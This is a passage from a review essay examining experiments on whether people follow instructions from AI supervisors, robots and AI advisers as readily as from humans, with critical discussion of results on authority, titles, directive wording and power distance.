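In *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) ran experiments in China in which supervisors asked employees to do good deeds. *Acta Psychologica Sinica*, a Chinese psychology journal, published the paper the following year. The total sample was 1,642 people, including 179 in pilots.

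The procedure resembled that of Lanz and colleagues. Participants imagined working for a company, said how much they would give or do for a cause, read a recommendation from a human manager or an algorithm, and then gave a final figure. The recommendations were demanding. One was to volunteer 416 hours a year, half of the available weekend hours. Another was to give 5,600 yuan of a 10,000 yuan bonus to a colleague in need.

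| Request | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walking for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Donation to a colleague in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Earthquake relief, with the donation evaluated | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Donation for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Volunteering at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 (plain AI), 0.62 (human-like AI) |

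The individual averages are not very reliable. The 1.02 in the third row means that participants with a human manager moved, on average, slightly past the amount he recommended, so some of them must have overshot it. In the volunteering experiment, answers in the AI group varied so much that the difference between supervisors barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and it missed the usual threshold once the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI. Still, the human scored higher than the AI in every row, and participants were stating intentions that had no consequences for them.

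In these results, people followed an AI less readily than a human, whether it asked them to be generous or to discriminate. This counts against one natural reading of Lanz and colleagues, that an AI's order makes people consult their conscience. If that were the full explanation, people should have followed the AI at least as readily as a human when it asked them to be generous.

Xu and colleagues explain the gap by evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will judge you badly. Participants agreed more strongly that a human manager would look down on them for performing poorly (4.25 on a seven-point scale) than that an algorithm would (3.83). In the first experiment to measure this worry, it accounted for only about a ninth of the difference in compliance. The earthquake scenario provides better evidence because the researchers directly varied whether the donation would be evaluated.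 Some participants read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, and write a report on them, while others read that the donation would not count. Average compliance was 0.61 when the donation counted and 0.26 when it did not, and participants complied significantly more with the human manager than with the algorithm only when it counted.

The review *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* describes a similar pattern in other research, in which people become less sensitive to social evaluation when they deal with AI.

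If this is right, much of what looks like respect for a human boss is concern about what the boss thinks of you. Fear of contradicting the boss is central to Hofstede's power distance index. Employees who obey out of fear have less reason to obey a supervisor they do not fear, so replacing managers with software could reduce obedience most where people had most feared their managers, unless the software reports to someone they fear just as much.

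### Robots in charge

Robots add a body in the room, which an email from an algorithm lacks. They also bring the experiments closer to Milgram's.

In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada describe testing whether people would obey a robot in a position of authority when they clearly did not want to. Participants renamed computer files by hand, a task that was tedious but not immoral, and the experimenter urged them to continue whenever they protested. Twelve of 14 people continued for the full 80 minutes with a human experimenter, compared with 6 of 13 with a small humanoid robot. It is remarkable that nearly half obeyed the robot, but the human was almost twice as effective.

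A Polish study found no difference in obedience to a robot and a human. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński, psychologists at SWPS University, published a version of Milgram's experiment in 2023 in which a robot played the experimenter for 20 people and a human did so for another 20. The experimenter told participants to press ten buttons, one after another, that supposedly gave another person stronger and stronger shocks. In each group, 90 per cent pressed all ten.

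Eighteen of the 20 people obeyed the robot, which is the highest rate of obedience to a machine in any of these experiments, and for the most harmful order. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the robot could have been a good deal less effective than the human without the study detecting it. The study also couldn't have shown the robot to be more effective, because nearly everyone obeyed the human.

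Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto had a robot suggest answers to difficult memory and attention tasks, and measured how far participants changed their answers towards the robot's. They introduced the robot either as a peer or as the one in charge ("formal authority"), and also varied whether it controlled rewards or penalties ("real authority"). In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson says the team expected the authoritative robot to be more persuasive but found the opposite. The robot also had more influence when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

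Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, found instead that people were more open to influence from whichever teammate was the leader, human or robot. At Cornell University in the United States, they put each participant in a team with one human and one robot, and appointed the human, the robot or nobody as leader. Participants liked the human better overall, but they judged the leader to be more competent even when it was the robot. This makes it harder to separate rank from expertise, because it suggests that giving a machine rank can be enough to make people think it is good at the job.

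*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews this research and calls the results on robot authority mixed. Besides the two findings above, it cites one experiment in which people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which people were less likely to accept punishment from a robot.

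Legitimacy, the belief that someone has a right to give orders, may explain why the two studies conflict. Saunderson concluded that an authority figure needs legitimacy to be effective, and that his authoritative robot may have had none. If a robot merely announces that it is in charge of an experiment, participants may find this absurd or presumptuous, whereas a robot that leads a team under rules everyone can see has at least been properly appointed. This explanation is only a guess, since neither study set out to vary legitimacy.

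In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) manipulated legitimacy across three studies and, in a more realistic setting, examined whether it explained compliance. They concluded that people fail to follow robot leaders when the robot's power seems illegitimate. The evidence is strongest for assigned roles in controlled decision tasks. A worker who has taken orders from an app for years, and whose pay depends on it, may no longer question its right to give them.

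People may also object to seeing a machine command someone else. In *Robot in Charge*, Li, Ju and Nass showed participants videos of a person and a robot together. Viewers trusted and liked both of them less when the robot was dominant. It made no such difference who dominated when the videos showed two people, so viewers apparently objected specifically to a robot dominating a person.

### Why the machine sometimes does as well as a person

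One possible explanation for the disagreement is that people obey a machine when little is at stake but balk when someone could get hurt. That would explain why the AI did as well as the human with the coins but worse with the pay cut. But it doesn't explain why people obeyed the Polish robot, which gave the cruellest orders, no less than the human experimenter, yet obeyed the Manitoba robot much less than the human even though its orders were harmless. It also doesn't fit the case of the Chinese supervisors, who asked for donations.

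The kind of order explains the results better. Waiting for a plus sign and pressing the next button are simple acts, and ordering them requires no judgment about anyone. A recommendation to cut a single parent's salary by $4,151 or to give away 5,600 yuan depends on a judgment about what someone deserves or owes. People may doubt that software can make such judgments and give its figure less weight, but still be willing to follow its simple rules. If so, they are treating the supervisor's figure at least partly as advice. The Manitoba study is again the exception, because renaming files required no judgment about people and participants still obeyed the robot much less than they obeyed a human.

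The most useful comparison may be between the humans. In the coin task, the human was an anonymous stranger. In the experiments on supervisors, he was a boss who decided on promotions or wrote evaluations, and in Manitoba he was a scientist in his own laboratory, face to face with someone who wanted to leave. So the machines may have had about as much authority as a stranger throughout, and the human superiors may have had more.

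Two other results fit this. The human manager's advantage in the earthquake scenario disappeared when he would not be evaluating the donation, and the human supervisor whom Lanz and colleagues described as lacking empathy and foresight did no better than the AI. The Cornell experiment fits less well, because a robot gained influence by becoming leader. The last experiment by Lanz and colleagues also fits less well, because the human did better than the AI despite being only a survey instructor with no power over anyone's career.

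An experiment could settle this by giving people the same order from a human superior, a human stranger, an AI that an employer has formally put in charge, and an AI with no position. If superiors have an added authority that a machine cannot acquire, only the human superior should get more compliance than the rest. If that authority comes from holding a legitimate position, the appointed AI should get as much compliance as the human superior. The coin task in its present form would be a poor choice, since people complied with even the experimenter's own rule barely more than with a stranger's.

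### Habitual obedience and the AI boss

If people obey a human boss more than an AI boss, the gap should be widest among people who accept hierarchy. These are the same people whom the power distance hypothesis expects to obey the AI.

Lanz and colleagues have the only direct evidence on this. At the end of their first experiment, participants completed a questionnaire measuring compliance without dissent, a general tendency to carry out a leader's commands completely. The scale comes from research on paternalistic leadership in Chinese organisations. It is similar to power distance orientation, but it measures a person's own obedience rather than their view of how much power managers should have, so it is probably better for predicting who will follow orders.

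The researchers then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding which kinds of people a treatment affects more or less. It repeatedly splits the sample by characteristics such as age or work experience, compares the AI group with the human group within each subset, and averages the results over 2,000 sets of splits. The researchers used it to estimate how much more or less each participant would have followed the AI than the human. The estimates ranged from −0.27 to 0.04 and averaged −0.08. Compliance without dissent was the most important characteristic, accounting for 37 per cent of the splits in the final model, followed by work experience at 21 per cent.

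Participants who scored high on compliance without dissent showed the larger shortfall. People who usually obey their bosses were less willing to obey an AI boss than a human one, by a wider margin than other people were. (One sentence in the article's discussion gives the opposite direction, but it contradicts the reported results and the sentences around it, so it looks like a slip.)

This need not contradict the power distance hypothesis, because a larger gap can arise in two ways. The figures below are invented, but their averages are close to the real ones.

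| Adherence (invented figures) | Human supervisor | AI supervisor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Version A:* habitually obedient | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| *Version A:* others | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| *Version B:* habitually obedient | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| *Version B:* others | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |

In version A, obedient people follow the AI more than others do (0.28 against 0.20), but they follow a human boss more still, so their obedience only partly carries over to the machine. In version B, they follow the AI less than others do, as if taking orders from software offended their sense of who should be in charge. The causal forest estimated the gaps between following a human boss and following the AI, which are the same in both versions. Version A would be compatible with the power distance hypothesis, while version B would contradict it.

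The finding also rests on a single exploratory analysis. Lanz and colleagues included 11 characteristics in it and did not report repeating it in their later experiments. They also gave participants the questionnaire after the task. Participants who had just followed a human boss's discriminatory order might well have rated themselves as more compliant than they would have before the task, and this alone could produce some of the pattern.

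None of these experiments reports a measure of power distance, and comparisons between their countries are inconsistent. Hofstede's scores are about 80 for China and 68 for Poland, against 40 for the United States and 39 for Canada. In the Chinese experiments, the plain AI trailed the human by 0.19 to 0.35 when the deed counted towards an evaluation or the scenario left this open, and in the mostly American ones it trailed by no more than 0.15. That suggests a bigger gap where power distance is higher. The robot experiments suggest the reverse, since the Polish robot did as well as the human experimenter and the Canadian one did about half as well. The orders, measures and machines differed between countries, so either pattern could have nothing to do with culture.

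## Do expert titles, directive wording and stated reasons make people follow AI advice more?

Authority framing changes only how a machine is presented, unlike replacing a human boss with a machine, which changes many things at once. Companies already vary this framing. Wysa and JoBot are therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions, but one company calls its product a "coach" and the other a "psychologist".

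In experiments so far, claims of skill have had a modest effect on how far people follow advice. Directive wording has strongly affected how people see the AI and how capable they feel, but the main study of this did not measure whether people obeyed.

### Impressive descriptions

Hou and Jung wanted to know why some researchers find that people prefer advice from algorithms and others find that they avoid it. They noticed that the human adviser was usually a doctor or some other expert in studies where people avoided algorithms, but usually another participant in studies where people preferred them. So they tried to produce both results by changing only the descriptions of the advisers.

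Hou and Jung asked American online workers questions answered with a number from 0 to 100, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. The workers then saw an adviser's number and gave a final answer. The advice was always the participant's first answer plus or minus a random amount between 6 and 9, so neither adviser added any information. Hou and Jung measured the weight of advice, which they call the influence factor.

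| Experiment | Algorithm | Weight | Human | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named AI system that had outscored most earlier participants | 0.57 | An online worker who had outscored most earlier participants | 0.45 |
| 2 | An algorithm that combined several online workers' answers | 0.45 | A group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity | 0.58 |

Ratings of expert power accounted for the difference in the second experiment, as in the first. But participants rated each adviser after seeing its advice, so some may have rated an adviser as more expert because they had just followed its advice.

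The descriptions also affected ratings of legitimate power, though none mentioned rank. Participants rated the AI system above the online worker (12.1 against 10.4) and the experts above the combined algorithm (11.8 against 10.4). Describing an adviser as skilled therefore seems to raise its perceived rank slightly, which makes it difficult to vary the two separately.

The third experiment used six descriptions and gave each participant one human and one algorithm.

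| Adviser | Weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 |
| Online worker with a high score | 0.41 |
| Randomly picked person | 0.44 |
| Named AI system with a high score | 0.61 |
| Algorithm combining workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Randomly picked computer | 0.56 |

A researcher would conclude that people prefer algorithms after comparing only the AI system with the online worker, but would conclude the opposite after comparing only the combined algorithm with the experts.

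This largely explains the conflict in the literature, but it is weaker evidence that an impressive label makes people follow a machine. The experts had significantly more influence than the other two humans, while the three algorithms did not differ significantly from one another. Only 43 people on average saw each description, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.10 between the AI system and the combined algorithm. These two descriptions also differed by 0.12 between the first two experiments. A better description of a machine may well add about 0.10 to the weight of its advice, but Hou and Jung's data don't establish this.

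An extra weight of 0.12 moved the final answer by less than one point on a 100-point scale, because the advice was on average only 7.5 points from the participant's first answer. Participants also had little reason to resist the advice, since it was never far from their first answers.

The experts' weight of 0.69 can also be explained without deference. It is the ideal weight if the experts' error variance is about 45 per cent of the participant's own, which a participant could reasonably believe.

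Hou and Jung kept only 212 of the 648 people they recruited. They excluded people who failed attention checks and anyone who, on any question, moved well past the advice or well away from it. They set these rules in advance, after seeing many people drag the slider at random in a pilot. But the rule about movement would also have removed anyone who reacted strongly against an adviser.

### Job titles

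A job title is a more direct signal of rank. Yanit tested the common practice of calling an AI an "assistant" in *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (2025). Jeon had earlier found that people were more willing to follow a customer service chatbot's recommendations when it had a higher-status title, suggesting that companies might do better with such titles.

Yanit ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read about an AI with either a lower or a higher title and rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they would be to use it. A separate group had rated how critical each task was, meaning how personal it was and how much harm a failure could do.

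| Task (criticality out of 7) | Titles | Willingness, lower title | Willingness, higher title | Gap in perceived rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday work (4.54) | Task assistant or task manager | 5.14 | 5.46 | 1.44 |
| Tutoring (4.98) | Teaching assistant or teacher | 5.22 | 5.54 | 0.71 |
| Improving a credit score (5.44) | Credit assistant or credit analyst | 5.02 | 4.63 | 0.40 |

The higher title made people more willing to use the AI for work and tutoring, and less willing to use it for credit. The differences are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for work and tutoring.

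According to Yanit, people with a lot at stake feel anxious and judge quickly, so they look for a helper, and "assistant" sounds like one. They may also feel that a high-status machine threatens their standing, and so see it as less human. The ratings partly fit this. Participants rated the "teacher" and the "manager" as more humanlike than the assistants, but the "analyst" as less humanlike and riskier than the credit assistant. Those who saw an AI as more humanlike also tended to see it as more competent.

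If people resent a machine that outranks them, that is a problem for the power distance hypothesis, because people who care about rank might resent it most. But the experiments don't show that rank or criticality caused the reversal. Yanit changed the task and the pair of titles together, and never varied the stakes within a single task. Participants may have preferred the credit assistant because it seemed to be on their side. A credit analyst typically judges borrowers for a lender, whereas a credit assistant sounds as though it works for the customer. The reversal also came from the pair of titles with the smallest gap in perceived rank, which would be surprising if rank were the cause.

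Yanit's participants also never received any advice. They read a description of the product and, in two of the experiments, saw a picture of it. Willingness to use an AI matters to a company choosing a product name, but it is a poor measure of obedience. A customer might avoid an AI credit analyst when given the choice, yet follow its recommendations when the bank requires its approval.

### A robot with an air of authority

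In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour alone, without a title or an institution. They distinguish this from borrowed authority, such as that of an android built to look like a famous professor. In earlier research, participants shredded documents when the android asked them to, but the effect depended on them knowing about the professor's achievements.

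Chang and colleagues started from the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. They interviewed 11 researchers about how they keep participants from suspecting an operator. These researchers limited what the robot could say and sense, and kept its timing and movement regular. Chang and colleagues did the reverse, because they reasoned that a robot would have more authority if it seemed unusually capable or seemed to have a person behind it.

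People in Taiwan watched videos of a museum robot, and 942 of them passed the checks. In one version, the robot gave brief answers, replied promptly, moved steadily and looked at the visitor before commenting on what she was doing. In the other, it held an open-ended conversation, replied after irregular delays, adjusted its path as it moved and commented on the visitor's actions with its back to her. Participants imagined being the visitor and said whether they would agree to four requests.

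| Measure | Plain robot | Robot designed for authority |
|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted, out of four | 3.42 | 3.53 |
| Felt presence of an authority in the room | 4.09 | 3.87 |

People agreed slightly more with the robot designed to seem authoritative, but they found it less authoritative. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in agreement was only barely so (p = 0.047).

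Within the experiment, people who felt more authority accepted more requests, by about 0.10 of a request for each extra point. The new behaviours lowered felt authority by 0.21 points, which should have reduced the number of accepted requests by about 0.02. But they also raised that number by 0.13 in some other way, so acceptance rose overall.

Chang and colleagues favor the explanation that the question about authority measured the museum's standing rather than the robot's own presence. Some participants did say the robot represented the museum. But if agreement counts as evidence of authoritative presence even when people report feeling less authority, it is hard to see what result would count against it.

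A simpler explanation, which Chang and colleagues also consider, is that people liked the talkative robot more. Several participants who saw the plain robot called its conversation cold or rigid. Among individual requests, the largest difference was in willingness to listen to an advertisement, at 99 per cent for the talkative robot and 92 per cent for the plain one. This fits the explanation, since people would presumably rather listen to an advertisement from a robot whose company they enjoy, whatever they think of its authority. The counts for individual requests imply slightly higher averages than the reported ones, so the details may contain an error.

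The requests were also easy to accept. Nearly everyone agreed to donate 1,000 yen, but nobody had to pay. Those who agreed only had to watch a 30-second video of the visitor complying, instead of a 4-second video of her refusing.

### Commands and consultation

In *Power Distance and Psychological Safety in LLM Counseling*, He and Chen (2026) tested the effect of telling people what they must do, which none of these labels or behaviours involved. They use "power distance" to mean how a message divides authority between the AI and the user, not a trait of the user or of a country. "Directive wording" and "consultative wording" are clearer terms for what they changed.

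They recruited 980 people in China, with an average age of about 25. Participants imagined that they had sent out many job applications, received few interviews and asked a language model for help. Everyone got the same plan, which was to choose one or two target areas, put the most relevant experience on the CV, prepare for interviews, and keep track of applications and adjust. One group saw only this plan, as a baseline. The other eight saw it with extra sentences:

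- Directive wording called it "the plan you must follow" and told people to take the steps in order.
- Consultative wording said they could adjust the plan and remained responsible for deciding what suited them.
- A reassuring tone said that it was normal to feel anxious and that nobody would judge them.
- A cold tone warned that their choices would be evaluated and that missteps could set them back.

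Four groups saw one of these additions and four saw a combination of two. Participants then rated their self-efficacy, the belief that they could solve problems themselves, on a five-point scale. The table compares each version with the baseline. For each combination, the last column shows the sum of the two additions' separate effects, which is what the combination would produce if the additions worked independently.

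| Addition to the plan | Change in self-efficacy | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | −0.820 | |
| Consultative | +0.560 | |
| Cold | −0.925 | |
| Reassuring | +0.445 | |
| Directive and cold | −0.373 | −1.745 |
| Directive and reassuring | −0.432 | −0.375 |
| Consultative and cold | +0.001 | −0.365 |
| Consultative and reassuring | +0.682 | +1.005 |

He and Chen conclude that directive wording shifts ownership of the decision to the AI, which makes people feel less in control and therefore less capable. They add that a directive message's authority can outweigh its reassurance, since self-efficacy fell even when the message was kind.

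He and Chen measured self-efficacy but not compliance, and they did not ask participants whether they intended to follow the plan. Lower self-efficacy could go with more compliance or less. People who have lost confidence in their own judgment may rely more on the plan, as He and Chen suggest when they write of deference. They may also give up on the job search, or resent the command and ignore the plan.

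The effects are also surprisingly large. Scores after directive and consultative wording differ by 1.38 points, almost a full standard deviation, on questions that were mostly about solving difficult problems in general. A sentence or two from an imagined chatbot seems unlikely to change people's view of their abilities that much. Participants who had just read "you remain responsible for deciding" may instead have taken it as a hint about how to answer the next questions. He and Chen found that the wording had no effect on optimism about the job market, so people were not just giving cheerful answers after cheerful messages, but they could still have taken the wording as a hint about independence in particular.

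The baseline creates another difficulty. He and Chen asked participants how far the AI seemed to be giving them orders. The average was 4.40 for directive wording, 2.84 for consultative wording and 2.27 for the baseline. Consultative wording therefore raised self-efficacy above the baseline even though the AI seemed slightly *more* commanding. If the sense of being ordered about were what lowers self-efficacy, consultative wording should have lowered it a little too. (The average for consultative wording appears to include the version with a cold tone, which may have pushed it up.)

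The same problem affects tone. Participants said they would feel safer expressing confusion to the cold-toned AI (2.82) than to the baseline AI (2.07), yet the cold tone alone lowered self-efficacy by almost a point. He and Chen reasonably say that they never meant the baseline as a neutral midpoint, but they then need something other than the impressions they measured to explain why self-efficacy rose or fell.

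In their analysis, perceived control accounted for 26.3 per cent of the benefit of consultative wording. They report no such analysis for directive wording, so the claim that commands harm people by taking away their sense of control is untested.

The combinations don't fit the account well either. Directive wording with a cold tone did less harm than directive wording or a cold tone alone. A limit on how low people could score can't explain this, because it might keep the two harms from adding up fully but wouldn't make the combined harm smaller than either one alone. Perhaps people read a consistently stern message as coming from a strict adviser, but find a command without any explanation merely rude. He and Chen offer no explanation, and the result could be due to chance, since the differences are only a little over twice their likely standard errors.

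The combination's milder effect may well be due to chance, because it did not appear in a second outcome. He and Chen also asked whether people could solve their difficulties *with* the AI's suggestions. On this question, directive wording lowered scores by 0.568, the cold tone by 0.372 and the two together by 0.580.

In the main results, reassurance seems to have worked about as well as usual but been too weak to cancel the larger effect of directive wording, which is a simpler explanation than authority overriding it. Reassurance reduced the harm of directive wording from 0.820 to 0.432, a gain of 0.388, which is close to the 0.445 it produced alone. The second outcome fits He and Chen's interpretation better, because reassurance produced a gain of only about 0.22 when the wording was directive, compared with 0.548 alone.

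Participants in He and Chen's study did not seem to read directive language as structure or care, although the researchers note that people may do so where hierarchy is the norm. China's high score on Hofstede's index might lead one to expect people there to accept an adviser's commands readily, but the participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, and the study did not measure how far each of them accepted hierarchy.

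### The source or its reasons

People may follow an AI because of the reasons it gives, rather than because it is an AI, but they also follow advice that comes without reasons. Hou and Jung's advisers gave only a number, and participants still moved about halfway towards it. Participants may not have been obeying the adviser, since half is the ideal weight to give an adviser who is as accurate as you are.

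A label can also make the same content seem more convincing. Hou and Jung's participants received the same kind of random number from every adviser, but they rated the AI system higher on informational power than the online worker (15.3 against 14.0) and the experts higher than the combined algorithm (15.5 against 14.1). Informational power should depend only on the content. People who say an AI's information persuaded them may therefore be responding partly to its label.

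Most participants in the robot study by Chang and colleagues said they had decided based on whether a request was reasonable and easy. Many insisted that they were free to refuse regardless of the robot's authority. People don't usually describe obeying an order this way, but they do like to believe that they decide for themselves, so their answers may not show why they complied.

Adding or removing the reasons is more informative. In a 2026 experiment on moral conformity, an AI's answers influenced people mainly when they came with reasons. This counts against deference, at least on moral questions, because someone who defers to an authority doesn't need it to give reasons.

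An AI that gives reasons may gain influence because it sounds knowledgeable, even if people don't think about the reasons themselves. Chang and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to follow a robot that used the language of an expert than one that simply listed facts.

An experiment would need weak reasons as well as sound ones to separate these effects. In an invented example, the weight of advice is 0.30 for a bare answer, 0.45 with a weak reason and 0.60 with a sound one. Half of the 0.30 increase then comes from having any reason, and half from the reason's quality. If an expert title raised all three weights equally, people would be trusting the source more but still judging its arguments. If the title instead brought all three weights up to 0.60, the quality of the argument would no longer matter, which would be much stronger evidence of deference. If the power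 distance hypothesis is right, this second pattern should be most common among people who accept hierarchy.

### Changes in behaviour and changes in impressions

The evidence for a change in behaviour is strongest for descriptions of competence, because Hou and Jung recorded what people did with the advice. However, the clearest differences involved human experts, and the decisions had no consequences. Stated reasons also seem to change people's answers. Job titles changed how willing people said they were to use an AI, which is at most a first step towards following its advice.

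Directive wording produced the largest change in how commanding an AI seemed, raising the rating by more than two points out of five, but it is not known whether it changed what people did. That can't be safely inferred from the rating. In the museum robot study, people agreed more with the robot that seemed less authoritative, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have picked the wrong robot as more persuasive.

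A better test could use job-search advice. Researchers could give real job seekers a plan with one poor step, such as leaving a relevant internship off their CV, in either directive or consultative wording, and then compare the CVs. If directive wording gives the advice more authority, more people should follow the poor step along with the good ones. If people resent being told what to do, they should follow fewer steps of either kind. If directive wording only makes them feel less capable, the CVs should look the same in both groups.

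## Do individuals who accept hierarchy follow AI more?

The experiments on titles and wording compared groups who saw different versions of an AI. To test whether people who accept hierarchy respond more strongly, researchers also have to measure each participant's power distance orientation. Country scores can't replace this, although *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) used them to describe individual participants.

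A few studies have measured power distance in individuals, or claim to have. None of them recorded whether people followed AI advice, so they can't show whether people who accept hierarchy follow it more.

### Questioning a biased recommendation

Gupta and colleagues predicted that people with high power distance values would question a biased AI less. To test this, they asked their 387 American respondents to imagine a friend who was like them in age, education and career but differed in race or, in a second version, in gender. Respondents read seven scenarios in which an AI treated the friend worse, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to question each outcome. For example, a bank's app offered the friend loans at higher interest, an employment app showed the friend jobs with lower pay, an airport kiosk sent the friend to an immigration officer, and a social network flagged the friend's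 posts more often.

The table gives the results for four cultural values. Collectivism means putting the group before oneself, and masculinity is Hofstede's name for valuing assertiveness and achievement. The F statistic compares the variation each cultural value explains with random variation. Here it had to exceed about 3.8 to be statistically significant.

| Cultural value | Racial bias: coefficient | Racial bias: F | Gender bias: coefficient | Gender bias: F |
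|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 0.23 | 97.48 | 0.18 | 59.34 |
| Masculinity | 0.16 | 35.42 | 0.24 | 83.02 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.19 | 27.15 | 0.13 | 12.28 |
| Power distance | not significant | 0.10 | not significant | 0.68 |

Power distance had no detectable effect, while the other three values were all associated with more questioning. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, mainly because the scenarios gave people no authority to defer to. People are unlikely to see a hotel booking app, for example, as a superior. The immigration kiosk comes closest because it acts for the state, but Gupta and colleagues analysed the seven scenarios together, so any effect specific to the kiosk would be hard to see. The AI also gave no advice or instructions, so respondents said only whether they would object to an outcome, not whether they would do as they were told.

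The AI's bias also always harmed the friend, while the respondent got the better loan or the cheaper room. Questioning the outcome therefore meant speaking up for someone else, possibly to the respondent's own disadvantage. That may depend more on loyalty than on willingness to contradict a machine, which could be why collectivism predicted responses so well. Respondents also only stated an intention, which had no consequences for them, and "question" could mean anything from a passing doubt to a formal complaint.

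Another problem is that power distance overlapped with masculinity. The survey's masculinity items were about men and women at work, such as whether it is preferable to have a man in a high-level position. People who agreed with these items also tended to agree that managers should not be questioned, and the reported factor loadings imply a correlation of roughly 0.67 between the two scales. Because the regression held masculinity constant, it compared people who felt the same about men in charge but differently about managers. Power distance may vary little among such people.

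Gupta and colleagues suspected this and ran the analysis again with power distance as the only cultural value. This time it was significant. They don't report the direction, but it can be worked out from the other results. When a regression leaves out related predictors, the coefficient of the one that remains becomes

$$b_{\text{alone}} = b_{\text{PD}} + \sum_k b_k s_k$$

where $b_{\text{PD}}$ is the coefficient of power distance in the full regression, $b_k$ is the coefficient of another value, and $s_k$ is how much that value rises with each point of power distance. The first term was close to zero. Masculinity and collectivism both rose with power distance, and both went with more questioning, so their terms are positive. Uncertainty avoidance was almost unrelated to power distance. The coefficient was therefore almost certainly positive, which means that people who accepted hierarchy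 said they would question the AI *more*, the opposite of the prediction.

That shouldn't be taken as a finding about hierarchy, because some respondents may have chosen high numbers whatever the question. People who preferred men in senior positions were also more likely to say they would question a gender-biased AI. Gupta and colleagues had predicted this on the grounds that masculine values emphasise merit, but it is a strange result for a scale that measures a preference for men. A habit of choosing high numbers is a simpler explanation, and it could also apply to the survey of civic honesty by D'Ottone and colleagues.

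A survey of teachers, *What Explains Teachers’ Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2024), makes this explanation a little more plausible. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), the survey found that uncertainty avoidance, masculinity and collectivism predicted higher trust in educational AI. The same three values predicted more questioning among the Americans. Someone can trust AI in general and still object to bias, but a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements would also produce both results.

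The American results are probably also less certain than reported. The 387 respondents gave 2,709 answers about each kind of bias, and the reported degrees of freedom (about 2,680) suggest that the analysis treated one person's seven answers almost as if they came from seven people. Correcting this would shrink all the F values, so the prediction about power distance would still lack support.

### Trust in automation and speed of decision

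*Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 360 students, 120 each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The students completed a power distance questionnaire and a 32-item scale of trust in automation in general, not in any particular system.

| Group | Correlation between power distance and trust |
|---|---|
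| United States | 0.003 |
| Taiwan | −0.113 |
| Turkey | 0.206 |
| All students | 0.077 |

Only the Turkish correlation was significant. The overall figure is compatible with a relation anywhere from very slightly negative to modestly positive (about −0.03 to 0.18). By the standard test for comparing correlations, the Turkish and Taiwanese figures differ by more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.01), so the relation may vary between populations. Chien and colleagues suggest that Turkish participants trust automation more when their organisation encourages its use. This explanation is close to the hypothesis, but a questionnaire about automation in general can't test it.

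These students also mostly rejected hierarchy. On a five-point scale, average power distance was 1.73 in the American group, 1.96 in the Taiwanese and 1.56 in the Turkish. A sample with so few people who accept hierarchy provides little evidence about how such people behave. And because trust is an attitude, even a strong correlation between power distance and trust would not show whether they follow a system's advice.

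In the US Air Force Research Laboratory study *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task* (Schwanz, Lui and colleagues, 2025), 103 people at an American university judged whether a display contained more squares or more diamonds. Of these participants, 81 per cent were South Asian. Over 1,155 trials, they worked with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, with one that was right 60 per cent of the time, and with no AI. The AI showed its answer and its confidence as a blue circle on a scale.

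Participants with higher power distance answered faster, by 0.07 to 0.08 seconds per questionnaire point, compared with an average response time of about 1.55 seconds. Schwanz and colleagues suggest that these participants may have seen the AI as an authority figure and relied on it for quicker and more accurate decisions. But power distance had no significant relation to accuracy, and its link to faster answers was just as strong when there was no AI, where deference to AI can't explain it.

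Power distance was not significantly related to speed when the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time. Schwanz and colleagues take this as a sign that people high in power distance regarded the AI as an unreliable authority. They cite Chi and colleagues (2023), who found that such people expected more of AI and tolerated unreliable AI less. If that is right, accepting hierarchy makes people both respectful towards a machine and demanding of it. The evidence is thin, because five cultural values, four outcomes and nine combinations of display and AI gave 180 slopes to test. About nine of them would reach significance by chance if culture made no difference.

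The study did not report how often people went along with the AI, but its accuracy figures offer an indirect clue. Participants were right 93 per cent of the time on their own, so even the better AI was worse than they were. Suppose someone adopts the AI's answer on a share $f$ of trials and otherwise performs as usual. With the weaker AI, that person's expected accuracy is

$$0.93(1-f) + 0.60f = 0.93 - 0.33f$$

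Copying the AI on a fifth of trials would lower someone's accuracy from 93 to about 86 per cent. People high in power distance were not noticeably less accurate in that part of the experiment, so they probably didn't copy the AI much more than others did. The analysis picked up differences of one or two percentage points for collectivism, so it would probably have caught a drop of about seven points. This is some evidence against blind obedience, but the task was easy and the AI had no title or official backing, so people had little reason to obey it.

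### Feeling powerful and accepting hierarchy

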